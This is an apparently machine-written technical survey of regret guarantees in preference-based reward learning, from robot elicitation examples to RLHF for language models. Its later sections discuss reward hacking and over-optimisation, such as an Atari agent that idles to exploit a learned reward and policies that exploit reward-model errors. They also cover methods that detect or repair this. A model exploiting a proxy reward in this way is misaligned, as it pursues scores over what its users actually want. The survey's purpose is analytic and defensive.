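If the uncertainty angle α is below 90° at the start, total regret is at most of order d² ln(T tan α). Otherwise, the system works in a smaller space where the set fits inside a narrow enough cone, and adds a dimension whenever a mistake points outside that space. Total regret is then at most of order d⁴ ln T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles this bound, while a bound linear in T would grow a thousandfold. However, d⁴ is 10,000 with only ten features, and the proof assumes the experts make no errors.

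### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues choose which questions to ask a user about how to weigh six outcomes of a heart-allocation policy. In the first of two phases, their system asks up to 30 comparison questions, each designed to cut through the centre of the set of weights still consistent with the user's answers. This cutting-plane method shrinks the set quickly, but it can stall, and the number of questions it needs has no limit known in advance. It can certify its accuracy only afterwards, from the diameter of the remaining set.

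The second phase provides the missing limit. The system keeps a list of millions of candidate outcome profiles, spaced so that one of them is close to the user's true weights. It has the user rank a random sample of these through comparisons, then deletes every profile that the ranking proves cannot be the best. It repeats this until few enough remain to compare directly. For d outcomes, the final weights are within ε of the true ones after an expected number of questions of order

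d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))

plus those from the first phase. With six outcomes and ε = 0.05, this expression is about 930 before constants. An error of 0.05 in the weights also limits regret to about 0.05 on any new menu whose options are at most 1 apart.

Real users needed far fewer questions. The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, answered an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74). These figures exclude people who gave up, typically after about eight questions, so they may understate the burden on a typical stakeholder.

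The guarantee assumes error-free answers, but the participants' answers did not fit that assumption. Each participant answered ten more random questions, and the learned weights predicted 80% of the answers that expressed a clear preference, or 94% when the researchers ignored disagreements over utility differences of up to 0.1. In simulations with noise of up to 0.1, the error in the weights stayed below 0.35, or seven times the target. The method stops at the planned point whether or not the answers are consistent, so an inconsistent participant gets the same certified error bound of 0.05 as a consistent one.

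## When the assumed model of the user is wrong

Every bound so far depends on an assumed model of the user. When that model is wrong, the calculation still produces a bound, often a reassuringly small one. The heart-transplant method, for example, certifies a bound whether or not the answers fit its assumptions.

### Mistakes treated as facts

Suppose the delivery robot's user, at 30° with β = 10, compares each pair of behaviours once, and the robot treats the answers as error-free. The user picks A over C, C over B and B over A. These answers require θ to be at most 23.2°, at most 66.8° and at least 45°, so no angle fits. Because the choices form a cycle, their difference vectors add up to zero:

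(0.3, −0.7) + (0.7, −0.3) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0)

The three values of w·ΔΦ then also add up to zero. None may be negative, so all three are zero, which leaves only w = 0.

An empty set at least alerts the designer, but it is rare here. This user makes at least one mistake in 31% of such triples, but the answers rule out every angle, leaving the set empty, in only 1.7% of all triples. In 28% of triples, the only mistake is choosing A over C. The answers then fit every angle from 0° to 23.2°, and A is best at all of them. The robot therefore certifies zero regret for A, but the user loses 0.090.

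### Setting β too high or too low

A finite β allows for mistakes, but only as many as the choice model predicts. In the earlier example, the robot always does A and, after one comparison of A with B, reports a 95% value at risk calculated with β = 5. If users are spread evenly between 0° and 90°, the share whose regret exceeds the reported figure depends on their true β.

| Users' true β | Bound fails for |
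|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% |
| 5 | 5% |
| Infinite (no errors) | 2.5% |

Ghosal and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in simulated grid worlds, where overestimating β raised regret much more than underestimating it. One reason is that a user's mistake counts more heavily against the true reward when the assumed β is higher. If the user picks an option that is worse than the best by g, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βg), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

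Two further propositions in the paper are less secure. The first is that if the user never errs, the true reward maximises the likelihood at any assumed β. But after the answer "A over B", the likelihood is highest at 0°, even if the user is at 30°. The second is that the posterior always becomes more confident as β rises, but the proof compares only the extremes. If the candidates are 0° and 44°, the answer "A over B" gives 0° a probability of 65% at β = 5, but the two are equally likely again when β is very large.

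Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who cannot estimate β to err on the low side. This is sensible after a few answers but can fail after many. Suppose an error-free user at 44° answers the same three comparisons repeatedly, and the robot assumes β = 5. Under that assumption the user should make occasional mistakes, so the robot treats their absence as evidence about how strongly the user prefers each option. Its posterior concentrates around 31.3° instead of 44°. C is still the right choice among the three behaviours, but in a new task with options up to 1 apart, the user could lose up to 0.22 while the calculated value at risk is close to zero.

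Brown and Niekum tested how β, which they call c, affects their value-at-risk bound. In 200 grid worlds, the demonstrator took an optimal action with 80% probability at each step and a random one otherwise. With c above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the feature-count bound. With c = 50, the bounds were even tighter but often fell below the true regret.

Random actions don't follow the exponential model, because the demonstrator takes them however much value they lose. With four actions, this demonstrator picks any particular wrong one about 5% of the time. If that action loses 1 in value, it is about 150 times less likely than the best action under the model at c = 5, and about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely at c = 50. A single random action at c = 50 therefore nearly eliminates the true reward. Earlier studies had used values of c between 25 and 500 for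 expert demonstrations. Brown and Niekum left open how to tune c for a particular person.

### Estimating β for each type of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β in a calibration phase. They tell the user which reward to pursue, collect feedback, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. They repeat this for each feedback type.

In simulations, a β fitted to five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards led to nearly the same regret as the true β. The fitted β did much better than a default of 1 when users were very unreliable.

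The estimate also affects which questions a robot asks, since the most informative feedback type depends on β. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. Using the right values was especially important when choosing questions, because the default of 1 undervalued comparisons. When the default was too high for every type, the right values mattered more for interpreting the answers.

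People also make systematic mistakes that no β describes exactly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated users who discounted the future too heavily, focused on the most intense moments, or overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β lowered regret for the first two groups, though often not as much as giving the robot the exact bias. It did not help with the optimistic or pessimistic users, whose best-fitting β varied between rewards, so a value calibrated on known rewards did not carry over to others.

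The exponential model closely described the behaviour of extremely short-sighted users, but about equally well under every candidate reward, so the good fit did little to show which reward was correct.

In the seven-person study, each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, and the fit for each reward used data from the other four. Fitting improved learning from demonstrations but not from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting helped most when the robot could choose between the two types of feedback. All these experiments measure the regret of planning with the posterior mean, so they don't test whether a value-at-risk bound holds as often as it should.

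### Wrong choice sets, priors and features

The modeller can also be wrong about what the user could have done. Suppose the user has never learned to do C and demonstrates A because it is better than B. If the robot assumes that C was an option, it infers an angle of at most 23.2° and certifies zero regret for A. But the true angle could be anything up to 45°, where A has a regret of 0.283.

The opposite mistake, leaving out an option that the user did have, cannot rule out the user's true preferences if the feedback is error-free. The robot only loses a constraint, so the consistent set is larger than necessary. A cautious modeller therefore includes only options that the user certainly had, which in this example means accepting a minimax regret of 0.283.

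A robot that learns from emergency stops can infer the opposite of what the user wants, because when nobody stops it, it assumes the user chose not to. If the user was out of the room while the robot crossed lava, the robot may conclude that crossing lava is worthwhile when the user thinks it isn't.

Value at risk also depends on the prior. Brown and Niekum used only uniform priors and left other priors to later work. Suppose the delivery robot's designer gives angles above 45° a prior probability of just 1%, spread evenly. If a user at 60° with β = 5 correctly answers "B over A", the posterior probability of an angle above 45° rises only to 6.5%. If the designer had given these angles zero prior probability, no amount of feedback could have raised their posterior probability above zero.

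A designer can allow for a moderately wrong prior. If the assumed density is within a factor of a of the right one everywhere, Bayes' rule implies that no posterior probability is too low by more than a factor of a². With a = 2, using the 98.75% value at risk as the bound keeps the true posterior probability of exceeding it at or below 5%. For behaviour A after the noisy answer "A over B", this raises the bound from 0.397 to 0.53.

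A missing feature is harder to notice. Suppose the user at 30° also dislikes noise, A is loud enough to lower its value to them by 0.5, and the robot has no feature for noise. The user prefers C to both others and B to A, which leaves angles from 45° to 66.8°. These preferences produce no contradiction, but the range excludes 30°, the user's true trade-off between speed and care. In a new task with two quiet options, (0.9, 0) and (0, 1), the robot picks the second and certifies zero regret, but the user loses 0.28.

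The designer can guard against this by assuming that missing features never change the difference in reward between two options by more than κ. Each answer then implies only w·ΔΦ ≥ −κ, and the final regret bound grows by κ if the missing features could matter in the new task too. With κ = 0.5, the possible angles run from 24.3° to 90°, which includes the true angle. The regret bound for the two quiet options rises from 0 to 0.41.

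### A budget for inconsistency

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, relax each answer in the same way but limit the total relaxation. They want to recommend housing policies to an agency for homeless people, whose staff may answer inconsistently or care about things that the model leaves out. After K comparisons, their set contains every w for which there are allowances ε₁, …, ε_K, all zero or positive, such that

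w·ΔΦₖ ≥ −εₖ for every answer k, and ε₁ + … + ε_K ≤ Γ

If the user reports a tie, w·ΔΦₖ must lie between −εₖ and εₖ, and the set still has flat sides. Γ is an amount of reward, so a budget of Γ = 0.46 would allow the user at 30° to choose A over C five times but B over C only once, because choosing B gives up more reward.

The table applies this to the delivery robot. The correct answers are those an error-free user at 30° would give, and the contradictory answers form the cycle described above. Minimax regret is calculated without randomising.

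| Γ | Range after correct answers | Minimax regret | Range after contradictory answers | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.2° to 45° | 0 | none | none |
| 0.10 | 15.7° to 49.1° | 0.10 | none | none |
| 0.29 | 0.8° to 56.8° | 0.29 | 44.4° to 45.6° | 0 |
| 0.46 | 0° to 64.0° | 0.30 | 29.6° to 60.4° | 0 |

With a budget of 0.29, the contradictory set is no longer empty but still excludes the true angle. With a budget of 0.46, the set includes the true angle, and C is best throughout. But if the answers had been correct, a budget of 0.46 would have raised the minimax regret from zero to 0.30, which is no better than asking nothing.

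Vayanos and colleagues suggest setting the budget Γ to 2σ√K erf⁻¹(2p − 1), where K is the number of questions, σ is the standard deviation of random shocks to the value of each option, p is the desired probability that the budget is large enough, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function. The formula assumes that shocks in opposite directions cancel, but the allowances cannot cancel because none is negative. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the budget for ten questions is 0.57, which is usually enough. For 100 questions the budget is 1.81, but a user who faces 100 choices with reward gaps of 0.106 would need 2.40 on average.

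Their method chooses questions to minimise worst-case regret over this set. Evaluating a list of questions is NP-hard even with only two options to recommend, so when questions can depend on earlier answers, the method plans just one question ahead. In simulations of this adaptive version, worst-case regret, normalised and averaged over different numbers of questions, was 0.38, compared with 0.77 for random questions and 0.58 for the best rival method. When all the questions had to be fixed in advance, it was 0.51 with the method and 0.66 with random questions. Vayanos and colleagues say the fixed version halves regret, but only the adaptive version does.

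In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested the adaptive method on real people, using the version that maximises worst-case utility rather than the one that minimises regret. The options were 25 policies for allocating critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients, each described by 16 features. The researchers computed in advance the best next question for all 29,523 possible sequences of one to nine answers. Each of the 193 participants answered ten of these questions and ten random ones, in either order. They then chose between two policies, one that the method recommended from each set of answers.

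Of the 155 people with a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the selected questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions. The selected questions also gave a higher guaranteed utility on average, 0.60 compared with 0.52. The study is good evidence that the selected questions lead to better recommendations, but it doesn't test the guarantee, because nobody knew the participants' true utilities. For the same reason, Johnston and colleagues could not check σ, so they set it higher than the original authors had and accepted that the results might be too cautious.

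### Demonstrators who are never optimal

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of allowance as Lazzati and Metelli, but for several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. The designer declares a limit εₖ for each demonstrator k, and the consistent set contains every reward under which all the demonstrators are within their limits.

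Bad demonstrations can reveal a lot, as in the delivery robot example. Suppose one person demonstrates A and another demonstrates B, with declared limits of 0.10 and 0.46 on how far they fall short of the best option. Under the true weights, at 30°, they fall short by 0.090 and 0.456. A's limit implies that θ is at most 30.7°, as before, and B's implies that it is at least 29.6°. The two poor demonstrations therefore almost determine the angle and identify C as best, though nobody demonstrated it. With looser limits of 0.2 and 0.6, θ can lie anywhere between 19.9° and 38.4°, and the minimax regret rises to 0.04.

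Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on the regret of the truly optimal policy under any reward in the set. They represent a policy by d, the share of discounted time that it spends on each state-action pair, and scale rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all the pairs. Write d* for the truly optimal policy. The first theorem bounds its regret by

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences, and (d, ε) can be any demonstrator and limit or any weighted average of them. The proof is short. Under a consistent reward, d falls short of the best policy by at most ε, and d* can be worse than d by at most the distance between them, since no reward exceeds 1.

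The second theorem does not need anyone to be close to optimal. It requires that for every reward r̃ under which d* loses more than δ, there is another reward r′ and a demonstrator k such that

- d* is optimal under r′, and demonstrator k falls short under r′ by between εₖ − δ and εₖ;
- moving from r′ to r̃ increases the advantage of d* over demonstrator k.

Under r̃, demonstrator k is then behind d* by more than εₖ − δ, and d* is behind the best policy by more than δ. Demonstrator k is therefore behind the best policy by more than εₖ, so the set excludes r̃. This means d* loses at most δ under every reward in the set.

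These theorems matter for the user because the robot could choose d*. If the worst-case regret of d* over the set is at most δ, the minimax regret is also at most δ, so a robot that follows the minimax policy has the same guarantee. A robot that plans with an arbitrary reward from the set has no such guarantee, because the set always includes the reward that is equal everywhere. Kim and colleagues avoid that reward by choosing the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline policy.

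They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the regret of the optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled demonstrations, regret fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

The theorems assume that the declared limits do not exclude the true reward. The second theorem also requires nearly exact limits, and knowing how far someone falls short already reveals a lot about the reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance. That may produce a good policy, but the guarantee no longer applies.

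### Regret that no method can avoid

In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask how well any algorithm could do with imperfect feedback. In each of K rounds, M sources say whether they prefer the learner's behaviour to a fixed reference. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's behaviour with some probability p, and each source's probability may deviate from p by a total of at most ω over all the rounds. Regret is the loss in p, not in reward.

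They construct two worlds that the learner cannot tell apart. In the first, the ideal judge prefers action 1 to the reference with probability ½ + Δ and action 2 with probability ½. In the second, these probabilities are swapped. In both worlds, every source answers by tossing a fair coin. Each source therefore deviates from the ideal judge by Δ when the learner takes the better action, and does not deviate otherwise. Setting Δ = ω/K (for ω up to K/4) keeps each source within its budget.

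The answers have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner can do no better than guess. If the two worlds are equally likely, it takes the wrong action in half the rounds on average and loses ΔK/2 = ω/2. For K = 1000 and ω = 50, the expected loss is 25. More sources do not help, because their answers do not distinguish the two worlds either.

Shi and colleagues combine this with the regret that ordinarily comes from learning from noisy answers, and prove that worst-case regret must be at least of order max(√(K/M), ω), up to logarithmic factors. When the transition probabilities are known and rewards are linear, their algorithm comes close to this bound, with regret of order √(K/M) + ω for a fixed number of features. It gives less weight to comparisons it is uncertain about, so that small biases do not build up.

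Pooling all the answers as if they were unbiased can lead to regret as high as ω√K. For K = 10,000, ω = 10 and one source, that is 1000, compared with 110 for the weighted method, ignoring constants. But the weighted method needs an upper limit on ω. If the real deviation exceeds that limit, the only guarantee left is the trivial one that regret is at most K.

### What a user can check from data

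The coin tosses also fit a model with no deviation, in which the user is indifferent among the two actions and the reference, so no test on these answers could show that ω is above zero. Other assumptions are partly testable.

Asking the same question twice gives some information about β. The user at 30° with β = 10 would give different answers 41% of the time on C versus A, but only 2% of the time on C versus B. The exponential model also predicts that log-odds add up, so the 4.56 for C over B should equal the 0.90 for C over A plus the 3.66 for A over B. If the answers clearly violate this, the model is wrong. Passing the test proves less, because someone who consistently misreads a display looks perfectly reliable, and the very short-sighted users fitted the model without revealing their reward.

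| Bound | Assumption it can drop | What it needs instead | Can data check this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | Error-free answers | A large enough Γ | Contradictions show the minimum Γ, but not whether it is enough |
| Worst-case regret | An optimal demonstrator | A large enough limit for each demonstrator | An empty set shows that some limit is too low, but a non-empty one proves nothing |
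| Worst-case regret | A complete choice set | Only options the user really had | Not from the choices, but the designer can ask the user |
| Worst-case regret | A complete list of features | A limit κ on what is missing | Only if the answers contradict each other |
| Value at risk | A known β | A calibrated β and the exponential model | Partly, with known rewards or repeated questions |
| Value at risk | An exact prior | A prior within a factor of a of the right one | Not from one user, but partly from many similar users |
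| Regret with imperfect sources | Unbiased answers | An upper limit on ω | No |

When data cannot determine one of these numbers, the designer can calculate how large it could be before the guarantee fails. For example, after the three correct answers, the delivery robot's regret is guaranteed to be at most 0.1 as long as the user's total inconsistency is no more than 0.1. Someone who knows the user can then judge whether that limit on inconsistency is plausible.

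## Reward models with learned features

In the delivery example, someone listed the features (speed and careful handling) before the robot inferred their weights. Nobody can write such a list for video game pixels or a written answer, so a neural reward model learns its features from data. Its last layer usually multiplies a vector of learned features φ by weights w. The reward is then still w·φ, but a network with up to billions of fitted parameters computes φ.

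If the designer freezes φ, the earlier methods still work. If φ can change too, the reward is no longer linear in the unknowns. The consistent set may not be convex, and there is no efficient general method for finding the largest regret over it.

Freezing φ makes every bound conditional on the learned features. Suppose the network gives two behaviours the same feature vector, although the user strongly prefers one. Then w·ΔΦ is zero for every w, so the calculated regret of picking the wrong one is also zero, and feedback about w cannot change this. The allowance κ for missing features would cover the error, but it is hard to bound what a network has failed to represent.

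### Ranking policies by risk

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian reward extrapolation, which uses frozen features to infer rewards for Atari games from ranked demonstrations. Earlier samplers had to find the best policy for each candidate reward, which took more than ten hours of training per sample in these games. Bayesian reward extrapolation avoids this step because the probability of a ranking depends only on the trajectories' total rewards.

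1. Train a network to compress four consecutive screens into 64 features. It practises reconstructing the screen, predicting later features, identifying the player's action, estimating the time between two screens, and predicting which demonstration ranks higher.
2. Freeze the network and add up the features along each demonstration.
3. Run a random walk over w alone, with its length fixed at 1. With 12 demonstrations, scoring each proposal takes only about 12 × 64 multiplications.
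4. Estimate a policy's average feature vector by playing the game, then multiply it by all the sampled weights.

With 66 comparisons, sampling 100,000 reward functions took about five minutes on a laptop. In small grid worlds, ten ranked random trajectories led to about as little regret as ten optimal demonstrations. Two ranked trajectories supply only one inequality, so they did far worse than two demonstrations.

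For each policy, Brown and colleagues report the posterior mean and 5th percentile of its total reward. They call the 5th percentile, which the total reward exceeds with 95% probability, a value at risk, but it bounds the policy's total reward rather than its regret. Bounding regret would require computing the best policy for every sampled reward function, which the method avoids.

| Game and policy | Posterior mean | 5th percentile | True score |
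|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, least trained | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider, most trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, least trained | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, a player that does nothing exploits the learned reward. It survives until the emulator stops after almost 100,000 steps, and a small reward at each step adds up to the highest mean in the table. The 5th percentile reveals the problem because some probable reward functions penalize those steps.

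The results are less encouraging for Breakout, where the best policy had by far the worst 5th percentile and doing nothing looked safer than a policy that scored points. No demonstration had scored above 32, so a game that reached 401 was unlike any of them. A low percentile therefore indicates unfamiliar behaviour, which may be good or bad. Brown and colleagues then added a recording of the best policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one of the idle policy, ranked below them. The policies' 5th percentiles changed to 289 and −13.5 respectively, which is the right order.

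Policies trained on the posterior mean reward beat the best demonstration in all five games tested. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on the mean reward scored 488, compared with 135 for the policy trained on the single most probable reward.

### Repairing a reward after a policy exploits it

Ranking a policy's bad behaviour and then updating the reward can be a method in itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a human-written proxy reward and learns a correction g to add to it. One of its test environments simulates a patient with diabetes, and the proxy there prioritises treatment cost over the patient's health.

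Each round trains a policy on the current reward, then collects comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy. The correction has to fit these comparisons. Two penalties keep the correction small where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, and favour lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising that of the preferred one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound that holds when total reward is linear in known trajectory features and users follow the exponential choice model. Over T rounds, total regret grows at most in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on average regret per round therefore falls to about a tenth. The bound also grows with the constant that made Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' ellipsoid so large.

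The bound applies to a variant that tracks every policy that could still be optimal and, when necessary, compares the two that differ most in uncertain directions. This is intractable for a neural correction, so the tested version leaves it out, and the bound does not cover that version. A second theorem guarantees that once the tested version's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But that theorem assumes error-free preferences based on regret, whereas the experiments simulated noisy preferences based on total reward.

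The support for the tested version therefore comes from experiments. Across three random seeds, it matched or beat every rival method in all four environments by the end of the preference budget. In the diabetes environment, training much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the repaired reward still had some error that the policy could exploit.

### Training on six types of feedback

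Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained neural reward models on ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and descriptive preferences. A description gives an average reward to a cluster of similar states and actions, and a descriptive preference compares two clusters. They generated all the feedback from true rewards and expert policies, with 10,000 pieces of each type. The ten environments were six simulated locomotion tasks, one robot-arm task, and three driving tasks. For each feedback type, they trained a reward model, trained a policy on that model, and measured the policy's true return.

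Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the highest returns, although demonstrations did best in the swimming task. In three environments, some feedback types led to policies as good as the expert's. In others, including the swimming task and a four-legged walker called Ant, every type gave much lower returns than training on the true reward. Descriptions did well partly because the simulation gives the learner numerical rewards that people would find hard to supply.

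When Metz and colleagues added noise to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. Moderate noise sometimes raised the final return, particularly for corrections. They suggest that the noise kept the model from inferring too much from nearly equal pairs.

A reward model's correlation with the true reward predicted the policy's return poorly. Policies for a humanoid body came close to expert performance despite low correlations, while policies for Ant were disappointing despite high ones. Two very different rewards can have the same best policy, and a small error in the reward model can greatly reduce the return if the policy learns to exploit it.

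For joint training, Metz and colleagues averaged the six learned rewards, either equally or with less weight on uncertain ones. In the running task HalfCheetah, the average matched the best single feedback type. In the walking task Walker2d, it did no better than a typical single type, even though the six models together had six times as much feedback. Averaging is a weaker way to combine evidence than intersecting sets of consistent rewards or multiplying probabilities, because no single reward has to fit all the feedback.

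These results are measured returns rather than guarantees, because each policy was scored under only one true reward per environment. The scores don't measure the policy's loss under other rewards that fit the same feedback.

### Worst-case regret for a language model

Developers often train language models on human feedback by fitting a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then training the language model to produce responses that score highly. As training moves the language model away from its starting point, the learned reward keeps rising, but a stronger held-out measure of quality peaks and then falls. This is called over-optimisation.

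Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, minimise worst-case regret over rewards close to the learned one. For a given prompt, list the possible responses and let r̂ᵢ be the learned reward of response i. The ambiguity set contains every distribution over rewards within a Wasserstein distance δ of r̂. This distance is the smallest average change in the rewards that turns one distribution into the other. Expected reward depends only on the mean, so the set reduces to all reward vectors s with

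|s₁ − r̂₁| + |s₂ − r̂₂| + … ≤ δ

Suppose the policy gives response i with probability πᵢ. The worst allowed error raises the reward of a single response by δ, which increases the regret relative to that response by δ(1 − πᵢ). The worst-case regret is therefore

max over i of [r̂ᵢ + δ(1 − πᵢ)] − Σ πⱼr̂ⱼ

The largest term belongs to a response with a high learned reward that the policy rarely gives. To minimise regret, the policy moves some probability from the top response to those with the closest learned rewards, and the radius δ determines how much. With three responses whose learned rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0.3, the policy always gives the first if δ is at most 0.2, because no allowed error can make another response's reward higher. At δ = 0.5 it gives the second 30% of the time. The third gets some probability once δ exceeds 1.2, and for very large δ the policy is nearly uniform.

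The table compares this policy with two others at δ = 0.5.

| What the policy optimises | Probabilities | Worst-case regret | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 1, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Worst-case value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

The policy that maximises worst-case value spreads probability so evenly across responses that its worst-case regret is higher than that of a policy that ignores the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, the policy that minimises worst-case regret earns at least as much true reward as the one that maximises worst-case value. But when the ranking is correct, always giving the top response is best, so the theorem applies to a case where hedging is unnecessary.

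A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the training algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt. It then adds a bonus to each response's learned reward. The bonus is larger for high-scoring responses that the model rarely gives. The algorithm also increases δ as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's current and initial response distributions grows.

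Wang and colleagues tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. They used a separate reward model as the measure of true quality. It agreed with the learned reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows the highest held-out improvement each method reached during training. GRPO is a standard method that reinforces responses scoring above their group's average.

| Method | Best held-out improvement | Learned-reward improvement at that point |
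|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, bonus shared, δ adjusted | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The full method reached a higher peak quality than GRPO, with a smaller rise in the learned reward. The simpler version did not beat GRPO, so the gain depends on how the algorithm shares the bonus and adjusts δ. Over-optimisation can still lower quality if training continues too long, and stopping at the peak requires a measure of true quality. The held-out reward model helped to set δ and tune the method, so it is a less independent measure of quality.

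### Choosing a radius or deriving a set

The regret guarantee holds only if the true average reward lies within the ambiguity set. Wang and colleagues get a starting value for δ by comparing the learned reward with the stronger reward model on a small sample of prompts, then add a tuned multiple of the KL divergence. Neither step ensures that the set contains the true reward. The set also allows an error of size δ for every response to a prompt, even if people have compared many similar responses.

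Some methods place the uncertainty in the last layer. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider all weights within a distance ε of the learned ones. For each sampled response, they calculate how far the weights would have to move before its score crossed the group's average, which would reverse the training signal. The formula is

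|score − average score| / ‖features − average features‖

A response that scores 0.2 above average and whose features are 2 away from the average has a radius of 0.1. Setting ε = 0.05 halves its training signal. On summarisation and instruction-following tasks, this method achieved the best results in most settings, as measured by a stronger reward model. But ε is a chosen quantile of the radii in each batch, so about the same share of responses counts as fragile regardless of how many comparisons the reward model learned from.

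A set derived from feedback is narrower where people have given more evidence. Ono and colleagues describe an earlier method, AdvPO, that builds such a region from the reward model's training data. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, include a Bayesian version, which approximates the posterior over the last layer's weights by a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹, where

H = λI + Σ ΔΦ ΔΦᵀ

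The sum runs over all comparisons, and λ sets the strength of the prior. If the delivery robot's user compares C with A ten times and λ = 1, the standard deviation of w falls from 1 to 0.38 along the difference between C and A, but stays at 1 at right angles to it. A ball has the same width in every direction, so it could not represent this uncertainty.

This simplified formula treats every comparison as equally informative. The exact formula multiplies each term by a weight of at most 1/4, which in this example gives a standard deviation of at least 0.64. The simplified intervals are therefore too narrow unless the designer widens them. Both the ball and the posterior also assume that the learned features are correct.

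### Calibrated uncertainty and selected responses

Yang and colleagues compared the Bayesian last layer with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to see how much its predictions vary. No method was consistently best. The choice of starting network mattered more than the method, especially for methods that freeze the features. Those methods did much better when the network had already been trained to predict rewards.

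The predicted bounds on preference probabilities had calibration errors below 0.01. But this measure only penalises lower bounds that are too high and upper bounds that are too low, so useless bounds of 0 and 1 for every comparison would score perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore also score how often a model is both confident and right. They do not test the effect of training a language model on the rewards.

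Other recent work builds the posterior differently. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of non-negative factors to reduce biases such as a preference for long answers, and reports substantially less over-optimisation. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that infers a posterior from a few examples supplied when it is used.

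Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a way to turn a posterior into a single cautious reward, using the entropic risk measure:

cautious reward = −τ log(average of exp(−r/τ))

The parameter τ sets how cautious the reward is, from the posterior mean when τ is large to the lowest reward in the posterior when τ is near zero. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and two score it 0. The mean is 0.8, and the cautious reward is 0.70 at τ = 1 and 0.16 at τ = 0.1. If the posterior is normal, the formula simplifies to the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. Applying this simpler formula to the ten models at τ = 0.1 gives −0.09, which is lower than any of their scores. Hahami and colleagues report no training experiments and stress that the result is only as good as the posterior.

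Even well-calibrated intervals can fail once a system selects responses by their scores. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and each learned score equals the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An interval of ±1.96 around a score contains the true reward 95% of the time. For the highest-scoring response, though, the true reward lies below the interval 92% of the time. A Bayesian posterior would correct for this by shrinking the scores towards one another, but only with the right prior and features.

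*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses the same problem in systems that generate several responses and return the one with the highest score. It subtracts a penalty from the scores of responses that are unusual for the language model, to try to keep those scores from exceeding the true reward. This works only if the penalty is at least as large as the reward model's error, which nobody can observe directly.

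None of the studies with a worst-case guarantee checked it against real users' preferences. Wang and colleagues and Ono and colleagues used another reward model in place of the user, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the preferences. Yang and colleagues came closest by comparing predicted probabilities with existing preference labels, but those labels cover fixed pairs of responses, not the ones a trained policy would seek out. A direct test of a regret bound would have people compare the trained model's answers with the best alternatives anyone could find.
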